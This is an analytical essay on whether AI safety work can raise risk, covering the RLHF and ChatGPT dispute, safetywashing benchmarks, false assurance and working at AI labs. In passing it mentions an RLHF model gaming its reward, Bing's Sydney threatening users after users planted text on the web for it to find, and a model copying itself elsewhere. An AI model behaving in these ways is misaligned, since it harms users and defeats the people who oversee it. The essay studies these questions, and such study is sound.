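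The importance of trust depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment takes years of careful work, competitive pressure may prevent a company from doing it, whatever the company's intentions. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. For people who share his view, technical research and governance depend on each other. Even if alignment is easy, developers could fail because they don't bother to do it.

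### Misaligned AI or misuse by people

Alignment protects people from an AI that pursues goals nobody gave it, but not from a person with bad goals and an AI that obeys. A general planning a coup has to persuade soldiers and officials to help, and some may refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, he would need far fewer people, and the better the systems followed his orders, the more dangerous he would be. Many essays by summit attendees argued that such risks could matter as much as misalignment.

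People who put misalignment first reply that the general would not stay in charge for long. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference who builds it, and worrying about dictators assumes that the hardest problem has been solved. The two sides often disagree because they differ on how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks it is nearly solved has good reason to worry more about who will control the AI.

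This affects which research looks useful. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk from misalignment but can increase the risk from its owners. Giving it firm values of its own might make it refuse to help with a coup, but might also make it harder to correct if those values are wrong. Information security, which one summit respondent recommended, helps with both dangers because it makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. But it does not stop a company or government from misusing a model it already controls.

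## How could AI safety work make things worse?

Research that makes an AI system more obedient can prevent an accident and also help a dictator. A safety project can therefore work as intended and still make the world more dangerous. People disagree about how often this happens, partly because critics of safety work raise three different objections and don't always say which one they mean.

Suppose researchers ask a donor for $1 million to develop a test that detects deception in AI models. One critic says the project is useless because no company will run the test. Another says it is worse than an alternative because the test will reduce the risk only slightly, and spending the same money on information security would reduce it more. A third says it is net-negative because companies will rush to release any model that passes. If the donor thinks the test is useless or worse than an alternative,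 she should put her money elsewhere. If she thinks it is net-negative, she should refuse even if she has nothing better to fund, and hope that other donors refuse too.

A critic can show that AI safety work wasted money by showing that its method failed. But to show that the work was net-negative, the critic has to point to something it caused that made a catastrophe more likely.

### Risk removed and time lost

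The harm that people in the field discuss most is a capabilities externality, a side effect by which safety work makes AI more capable or brings powerful AI sooner. Critics have long said this about RLHF. Whether such a side effect outweighs the benefit depends on three quantities. Let b be the number of percentage points by which a project directly cuts the risk of catastrophe, s the number of years by which it brings powerful AI forward, and v the number of percentage points of risk that one extra year of preparation would remove. The project is net-negative if

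s × v > b

For example, suppose a project cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points and brings powerful AI forward by one week, or 1/52 of a year. It breaks even if v is 0.52 points a year. People with other values of v will judge the same project very differently:

| Risk removed by an extra year (v) | Risk added by losing a week | Overall effect of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.038 points | Risk rises by 0.028 points |
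| 0.52 points | 0.01 points | No change |
| 0.1 points | 0.002 points | Risk falls by 0.008 points |
| −0.5 points | −0.01 points | Risk falls by about 0.02 points |

The last row describes someone who thinks delay is dangerous and so counts bringing AI forward as a second benefit of the project. This has the same effect on the sum as reversing the sign of s. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has at least considered that delay could be dangerous. In a passage quoted in *williamkiely's shortform*, he explains why he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He doubted that anyone but the signatories would stop, and said that a pause "could actually have made things worse".

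The condition covers only risk, but Jamie Harris, a reader of the EA Forum, pointed out that safety work may also have delayed AI's benefits. Someone who cares about people who would die waiting for those benefits will want v to be fairly high before accepting any delay.

Estimating s is also hard. If another team would have published the same technique a month later, the project brought the technique forward by a month at most, and powerful AI by less. An average of a week per project is probably far too high, since a thousand such projects would have brought powerful AI forward by 19 years. But a smaller s is not enough to justify a project if its b is smaller too. In this example, a project is worth doing only if the ratio of b to s is greater than v, meaning that it removes more than v points of risk for each year it brings powerful AI forward.

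Safety work can lead companies to release AI sooner, even if it doesn't make any model more capable. The researcher Wei Dai, quoted in Anthony DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can easily understand from those they are likely to miss. Leaders will probably hold back a model while an obvious problem remains, so solving that problem brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on the obvious problems has low or even negative expected value. This argument is convincing only if companies do wait. If they would release the model anyway, solving the obvious problem makes the release safer without bringing it forward.

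### False assurance

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) covers other possible harms. Elias Schmied posted it on the EA Forum on 19 June 2026 because he knew of no good list for the whole field. He doesn't think AI safety has done more harm than good so far. He put the chance that it has been net positive at "maybe 60%" and said he held this estimate very loosely.

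One harm on his list is a false sense of security. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches half of all dangerous models. If the company would have released the model untested, the test cuts the chance of a dangerous release from 10% to 5%. If the company would have waited for a better test, the test raises that chance from zero to 5%. The test is equally accurate in both cases, so nobody can tell from its accuracy whether it did harm.

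Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, described a similar danger in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. A promising alignment technique might excite people so much that they drop another approach. If the technique then fails and the abandoned approach would have worked, the research has done enormous harm.

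Safety tools can also create new dangers. A reader of *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* on LessWrong noted that security software often has privileged access to the systems it protects, which gives attackers another way in. A program that monitors a company's AI models could have the same weakness.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Safety-washing means using safety work or language to make risky development look acceptable. Safety-washing is easier when any improvement in a model raises its safety score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how many benchmarks have this problem.

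The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with the capabilities score is that high is hard to distinguish from a capabilities test.

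| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists tricks designed to get harmful answers | −42.8% |
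| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capabilities. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. It may do this even when a benchmark's creators have warned against it. For example, scores on one set of questions about social bias had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, and its creators had included it only as a comparison for the real test, but Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety measure.

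The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject being studied. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model can look better calibrated when it isn't.

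A high correlation mostly supports the charge that the work is useless. If larger models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, working on that problem may waste researchers' time, but it doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. The study also compared different models, so it doesn't show the effect of applying a safety technique to one model. The technique could raise that model's TruthfulQA score without making it any better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues thought researchers would not keep to comparing the same model with and without a technique once a benchmark became popular.

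The figures describe older models such as Llama 3, and Ren and colleagues advised developers to measure the correlations again as training methods changed. People still raise their broader concern that safety claims can serve as publicity. In a 2026 comment on Schmied's list, Geoffrey Miller called safety-washing the most significant risk on it and accused companies such as Anthropic of recruiting naive young effective altruists for work he considered little more than corporate virtue-signalling.

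### Power, politics and hostility

Some safety measures reduce one danger but increase another. If only two companies can build powerful AI, it is easier for governments to regulate them and for the companies to agree to slow down. But Helen Toner, in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, warned that this would give very few people control of an extremely powerful technology, which has historically gone badly. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%.

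Suppose a licensing law would remove a tenth of the risk of losing control of AI but add one percentage point to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The law cuts total risk by four points for someone who puts the chance of losing control at 50%, but raises it by almost a full point for someone who puts that chance at 0.1%. Schmied adds that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover because, as Karnofsky also suggested, a human ruler may be more likely to inflict suffering deliberately. In that case, a project that prevents an AI takeover but makes a human one more likely could do more harm than good, even if it lowers the total chance of a takeover.

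Even a good proposal can backfire if AI safety becomes a partisan issue. If one party adopts the cause, the other may oppose even modest rules and repeal them when it wins power. Activism could provoke such a backlash, but so could quieter work. Karnofsky thinks AI is especially prone to backlash because whatever someone wants to achieve, some coalition wants the opposite. In global health, by contrast, almost everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases.

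Safety work could also harm AIs or turn them against people. If powerful AIs behave much like human characters, one kept under constant surveillance and restraint might come to resent the people responsible. If AIs have experiences that matter morally, methods for controlling them could cause suffering on a huge scale. Schmied thinks this possibility would also make preventing human extinction substantially less valuable, presumably because AIs could live worthwhile lives without people. These harms are among the most speculative on his list, and they would be hard to check for because a system's complaints might only imitate human writing.

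Schmied also worries that the field will become less honest as it grows and becomes more professional. An evaluator who depends on a company for access to its models, for example, might leave an embarrassing result out of a report. Other safety researchers would then build on false findings, and governments would have less reason to believe later warnings. A forum member called titotal added that someone who takes the arguments for AI doom very seriously might turn to violence.

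Schmied leaves two familiar worries off his main list. He doubts that stories about evil AI in the training data will much affect how models behave, because developers train the models so heavily afterwards. He also doesn't expect safety advocates to lose credibility if disaster doesn't happen, since many of them don't confidently predict one.

### The climber and the chalk

In *AI safety* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more sweeping argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A kind bystander should refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, and she may then die instead of breaking a few bones.

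Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things can be expected to go.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, in expectation, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a philosophical puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible. They challenge readers to say which premise is false.

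Safety measures might prevent the failure altogether, but they would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a weak AI would certainly cause an accident that kills a million people, and a safety measure prevents it but allows development to continue until a stronger AI could kill a billion. The measure saves lives in expectation only if the stronger AI has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this fast, because it depends on fallible people and institutions and, unlike causing damage, requires precision. Even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, a single lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough.

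The third premise is weaker. Chalk makes a difference only if the climber would get less far without it. One LessWrong reader observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even though they know of no promising alignment methods. If so, withholding safety measures would do little to stop them. Another reader objected that the most prominent safety proposal is to halt development. An effective halt would keep AI less powerful, whereas chalk helps the climber get higher. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible implication of their argument. At most, then, the argument counts against safety measures that help development continue.

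The argument also focuses on the first failure, although the total harm is what matters. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000. Saving the village would make the first successful attack much larger, but one should still save it. Allowing its destruction could be justified only if that would help to save the town or the city, for instance by prompting better security. They concede that a case like this needs a fuller calculation.

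An early AI accident that killed 10,000 people would save lives in expectation if it made a later disaster that would kill a billion even slightly less likely, by more than one in 100,000. But the measure that prevented the accident might lower the chance of the later disaster by more than that, because engineers would learn from it. An accident could also lead to a bad law or a secret military programme. Whether the accident would save lives overall depends on which of several small, unmeasured effects is largest, and the climber example can't settle that.

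Two of the three philosophers returned to the role of accidents in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne), which describes four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity, people might ban the dangerous research, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals. Someone who counts on a ban will want to use accidents to win support for it, while someone who counts on detection has to prevent them. The same safety measure could therefore make one kind of survival more likely and another less so. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the three philosophers have not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. If he is right, a more powerful AI is less of a threat than the climber argument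 suggests, and helping development continue is less dangerous.

### What to do when the sign is uncertain

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone on a concrete safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were "worse than 51/49", though still barely better than even. He put the chance of doing good at "50+ε%" because he was judging the work by its effects over billions of years. When Wiblin suggested 60 to 40 for effects over the next few decades, Karnofsky thought that more reasonable. He also said that bed nets would come very close to 50/50 if judged by their effects on all future generations.

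His answer applied to individual projects, but he was more confident about the field as a whole. Suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, independently of the others. With 1,000 projects, the chance that they do more good than harm is about 73%. With 10,000, it is about 98%. But projects are not independent if they share a mistake. If the whole field wrongly believes that faster AI progress does little harm, for example, doubling the number of projects doubles the harm.

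DiGiovanni is more pessimistic, and doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to say which are larger without making an arbitrary judgement, especially since people have probably not thought of every effect. In the comments on Schmied's list, he argued that the known effects are a tiny and biased sample, so extrapolating from them is dubious. Schmied replied that he was sympathetic to something like extrapolation in general. If DiGiovanni is right, 51% is no better supported than 49%, and a donor cannot decide what to do by calculating expected value.

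A donor who can't tell whether AI safety work does more good than harm still has no reason to prefer doing nothing, since keeping her money also affects the future in ways she can't predict. Her uncertainty gives her more reason to go by the effects she can foresee, which may lead her to fund bed nets. Karnofsky himself says that people who want a smaller but more reliable impact should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare.

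Caution is easier to defend as a way to choose between projects than as a reason to reject them all. A cautious funder can prefer work that helps against several dangers, such as information security, and ask applicants how their results might speed up AI. But if Karnofsky's odds are right, a funder who rejected every project with a serious chance of doing harm would fund nothing in AI. Even keeping options open by giving a government the power to intervene later can backfire. Karnofsky points out that this is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office or how they will use that power.

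A donor who still trusts her probabilities can use ordinary expected value, but she should expect much less from each grant. If the odds are 51 to 49 that the $1 million AI grant discussed earlier helps rather than does equal harm, its expected gain falls from 8,000 lives to 160. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important cause, but because of this uncertainty he doesn't think it beats the others by orders of magnitude.

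With odds this close, finding out whether a project would help or harm can be worth far more than the project itself. If the donor knew this in advance, she would make the grant only in the 51% of cases where it helps, for an expected gain of 4,080 lives, about 25 times the expected gain from making it without knowing. She couldn't learn this for certain from any study, but researchers can check whether a technique made models more capable, and former employees may be able to say whether a company released a model sooner because it had passed a test.

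## Did safety research speed up AI?

The best-documented argument over whether safety research has sped up AI is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, one of the method's developers published a defence of it. A critic replied in the comments that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and so drawn billions of dollars into AI. Both quantified their claims, so readers can see where they disagree.

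### How RLHF works, and why safety researchers built it

A company first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. It then usually trains the model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In RLHF, people rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The company then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. These later stages need little computing power or data. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the initial text prediction used 98% of both. Training on predicted ratings can go wrong because they only approximate what people want. OpenAI once rewarded a model for positive-sounding text, and the model learned to answer every prompt by describing a wedding party.

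In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take actions they rated highly. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this would take an impractical amount of human effort, so they had little interest in its deeper problems, such as an AI that turns on people too quickly for them to correct it. Christiano wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers could study those problems and test fixes. In an early demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. A formula that researchers spent two hours writing for the same task produced a less elegant flip.

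### Christiano's defence

Christiano argued that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' profits, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and engineers had other ways to fix obvious faults. He expected RLHF to become more valuable over time, but thought others would have developed it by then anyway.

He also thought that safety research contributes little to AI progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to make AI more capable. A rough calculation supports him. If 1% of AI researchers work on safety, and their work advances capabilities a tenth as much as work aimed at capabilities, they account for about 0.1% of progress, or about nine hours' worth a year. The 1% roughly matches the movement's own figures. The factor of ten is a guess by a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety. But this is an average, so a single project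 could have contributed much more, and critics think RLHF did.

Christiano thought that even if avoiding RLHF had slowed AI down, most of the gain would have been lost later, because people would have kept underestimating language models and progress would have jumped once they realised their mistake. He would rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because companies that start from low spending can scale up faster. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study. This argument is the weakest part of his defence. It requires the later jump to cancel most of the delay, but he didn't estimate how large the jump would be. The extra time might also have gone into training researchers or writing laws.

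In a footnote he added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten.

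### The reply about ChatGPT

The main critic, whom Christiano calls Oliver, thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In his view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and these effects advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He attributed most of that advance to RLHF.

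Oliver also doubted that anyone else had been about to do the same. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, though the gap was nearly two and a half years. He also said that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, much of whose staff came from OpenAI. That was not quite right, because DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Sparrow's developers included Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models before he moved to DeepMind. So the method had spread beyond OpenAI partly through the same small group of safety researchers.

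He also accused the method's defenders of inconsistency. They had earlier told him that RLHF might well not happen without them, but now they said that others would have done it. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to do it, but had wanted to do it early, before it mattered commercially, so that work on the next steps could begin. This position is coherent, because a technique that arrives three years early gives safety researchers a three-year head start, but brings products sooner only if companies would otherwise have lacked it when they needed it.

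Christiano conceded, however, that the head start had been less useful than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up methods worked badly on GPT-3 and only began to work on later models. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, to produce interesting results on models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other things.

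Christiano thought ChatGPT's success had more to do with the product than with RLHF. In his view, OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He pointed out that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which was trained without it. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. OpenAI had trained it to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

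Christiano and Oliver also disagreed about John Schulman, who, according to Kara Manke's interview with him for UC Berkeley, led the team that developed ChatGPT. Christiano was confident that Schulman would have built something equally good without the earlier research, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. Oliver thought Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped the work if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was helping to commercialise AI.

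### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

The two sides came closer to agreeing once they considered how much sooner the extra investment would bring human-level AI. Oliver guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano had not realised that Oliver was counting so broadly, and said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had raised the total by $10 billion, or 2 to 5%. He guessed that such an increase would bring human-level AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks overall, though he had not thought about this much.

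Oliver thought each of these dollars would speed up AI three to five times as much as an average dollar, because more of the money would go directly towards human-level AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Oliver himself estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

| Question | Christiano | Oliver |
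|---|---|---|
| How much investment did ChatGPT add? | Would probably accept $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| How far did its release bring powerful AI forward? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of this was due to RLHF? | Little, since imitation would have had a similar effect | At least half |
| How far did the research bring powerful AI forward? | A few days, for his own part in it | At least 4 to 8 weeks (calculated) |

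The nearest ends of their ranges for the release of ChatGPT differ by only a factor of two. Their estimates for the research itself are much further apart, mainly because they disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. If an extra year of preparation removes two percentage points of risk, losing four to eight weeks adds 0.15 to 0.3 points. By the break-even condition, RLHF would have to reduce risk by more than that to be worthwhile.

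Part of the early disagreement was about statistics. Christiano objected that if GPT-3, Google's decisions and many other events each deserved as much credit as Oliver gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in AI investment. A later comment pointed out that when independent events push investment up or down, the squares of their effects add up, so a hundred events worth $10 billion each produce a typical swing of only $100 billion. This made Oliver's figure less extreme than it had seemed.

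Oliver worried even more that ChatGPT had brought Microsoft and Google into the race, because he thought both would be less careful than the existing AI companies and would make regulation harder. Another reader replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs could frighten the public into supporting regulation. Christiano also thought an earlier awakening to AI was plausibly good. So the two sides could have agreed on the number of weeks and still disagreed about whether the effect was harmful.

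### Sydney as a natural experiment

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Oliver, relying on guesses by the writer Gwern, believed that Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and, in the comments on Christiano's post, cited it as evidence that RLHF had made a successful product possible.

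Another commenter answered that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting text there for it to find. Oliver accepted that poor data might explain Sydney's behaviour, but he offered to bet that if Microsoft relied only on more supervised training, the chatbot would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

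One reader suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. If so, RLHF could matter commercially even if it barely changed average quality.

Later evidence fits this suggestion, showing that RLHF made models much more useful without making them much more knowledgeable. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, found that the model averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards.

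The evidence from Sydney remains ambiguous. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, which supports Oliver's view because it suggests that even a very strong model could be a poor product without the right training. But soon after the launch, Microsoft had also limited conversations to a few turns and kept the chatbot running. Christiano had said that this kind of crude fix could stand in for RLHF.

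Companies have since also used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model called R1-Zero had learned to reason through this kind of training, without any human ratings. Christiano's critics can argue that RLHF researchers had already worked out how to apply reinforcement learning to language models, while his defenders can answer that one of the largest later advances did not need human feedback.

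### Safety that companies want anyway

The charge continued after the 2023 dispute. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities without protecting the world from dangerous technologies. He had attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined further involvement. In a later talk, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) called methods like RLHF "market-supplied safety" because they give customers what they want and spare companies embarrassment. He found Christiano's defence "thoughtful but unconvincing".

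But Nielsen's argument partly supports that defence. If companies have strong commercial reasons to develop a technique, they would probably have developed it only a little later without help from safety researchers. Nielsen says the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users in 2016, helped give OpenAI and Anthropic an incentive to develop such methods. His argument is more persuasive as a reason for safety researchers to work on problems that companies won't pay to solve.

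### Is RLHF typical?

The Long-Term Future Fund manager who suggested the factor of ten had reviewed how people in the AI safety community had advanced capabilities in the past. The manager thought the vast majority of those advances came from people who were trying to advance capabilities, and that the only exception was a few researchers who began applying RLHF.

Linch, a grantmaker who answered questions in the fund's "Ask Us Anything" session in September 2023, also thought RLHF was probably the strongest example of technical safety research that had this side effect. Linch worried too about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges answers against written principles. On most views of the problem, Linch expected "prosaic" alignment, or work on AI built with current methods, to have larger side effects on AI capabilities than other research. The fund's members were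 more optimistic about prosaic work than Linch thought most LessWrong users were. The fund had not tracked the harm done by its past grants well enough to list the worst grants.

Work on current methods plausibly carries more of this risk, because companies can immediately use a better way of training today's models but can do little with a theorem about idealised agents. But researchers can also test a safety technique more easily when it applies to existing systems, so a funder who avoided all work on current methods would reduce the risk but lose much of the evidence about what makes AI safe.

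### Interpretability

People who understand why a model works may be able to build a better one. In the clearest example, work done partly for safety helped researchers improve a model design. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, the parts of a model that notice a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Researchers at Stanford then used a test based on induction heads to find out why a rival to the transformer, the standard design for language models, was worse at handling language. They used what they learned to build an improved version of the rival, called H3, though it did not displace the transformer.

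Interpretability can also help sell AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need decisions explained.

The best defence of interpretability research is that companies mostly improve their models with more computing power, better data and trial and error, and that interpretability researchers explain the results afterwards. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, were worse than much simpler detectors at spotting harmful requests. The team gave the tool lower priority. A tool that does badly at a task its own researchers chose has probably not sped up AI much. But this defence also suggests that the research has so far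 done little for safety. If interpretability improves enough to show reliably why a model is deceiving people, it will probably also help engineers find out why a model is failing at a task.

### Evaluations and benchmarks

A good test of dangerous abilities can also help a company increase them, because engineers need a way to tell which version of a model is better. If a computer can mark the test, the company may be able to train a model directly on similar tasks. Many safety benchmarks closely track capabilities, so a company can raise its score on them just by building a more powerful model. Evaluators also build software around a model to find out the most it can do, and others can copy that software. The fund manager mentioned above worked at ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities, but had hesitated to join, mainly because of direct effects on capabilities and the risk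 of safety-washing.

Two events in 2025 showed how closely measuring AI and improving it are connected. In January it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the set and is known for measuring AI progress, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. In April, three former Epoch researchers launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Mechanize's stated goal is to speed up automation, so this was not a side effect of safety work, but the skills needed to design a realistic test are also useful for designing a training task.

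Defenders of evaluations can reply that AI companies already have many tests and far more money to create new ones, so they rarely learn much from another public benchmark. Governments and the public have fewer alternatives. Christiano's worry that people would underestimate AI until progress suddenly jumped is also a better argument for evaluations than for RLHF, since a test can reveal what a model can do without making the model more useful. But investors also read the results, and an alarming score can attract money as well as regulation. Evaluators could reduce the harm by keeping their test problems and software private, but outsiders would then find it harder to check their results.

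### What can be measured

Researchers can measure the direct effect of a safety technique by training the same model with and without it. They should compare the worst answers as well as the average ones, because the exam scores alone would have suggested that RLHF made almost no difference to GPT-4. They can also check whether other teams used a piece of research, as the Stanford team used the work on induction heads.

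It is harder to find out how long a technique would have taken to appear without safety research. The best evidence would be a team that developed it without learning from safety researchers. For RLHF, neither Anthropic nor Sparrow is a clean example, because both involved people who had worked on it at OpenAI. Without such a team, historians have to rely on what people like Schulman say they would have done.

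OpenAI's internal records might show whether its managers would have released ChatGPT without RLHF, but not when Google would then have released its own chatbot or whether that chatbot would have attracted as much investment. If Google had released one within two months and it had caused the same excitement, most of the speed-up that Oliver attributed to RLHF would have happened anyway.

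## Does working for an AI company reduce the risk or add to it?

People worried about AI helped found or fund all three companies that effective altruists argue most about joining. Shane Legg, who expected superhuman AI and feared it, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Its early investors included Peter Thiel, whom the founders met through a Singularity Institute conference, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on existential risk. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015, partly because they didn't trust Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to develop powerful AI safely. The OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021 left partly over differences about safety. Anthropic's early investors included Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism who was later convicted of fraud over the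 collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money, so the grant was mainly an attempt to gain influence. In November 2023 the board, which by then included Toner, fired Altman for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had opposed him were gone. This counts heavily against seeking influence this way, since few outsiders could hope for more influence than a board seat gives. But nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved in the previous six years without such directors.

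Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, thinks effective altruism and related communities had a large effect on how soon powerful AI will arrive. He would feel better about a world without any of the three companies, though he is quite unsure. He also wrote that he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than he had judged the character of FTX's leaders.

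Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, made a harsher charge from outside the movement. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that the movement was driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. The movement's money and people did help to create two of the main competitors, but that doesn't show there would have been no race without them. Google's researchers invented the transformer without the movement's help, and Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build on it. The charge is most convincing about the race's timing and about Anthropic, which would probably not exist if its founders had not worried about safety.

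### The arguments for and against joining

80,000 Hours set out both sides in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review that it substantially revised in August 2024. Safety researchers inside a company have access to the most advanced models, and may also have more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Security staff can stop thieves from copying a model, which is useful even if the company is reckless. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by someone about to join a company's safety team, adds that insiders can see how companies really develop AI and so make better predictions about it.

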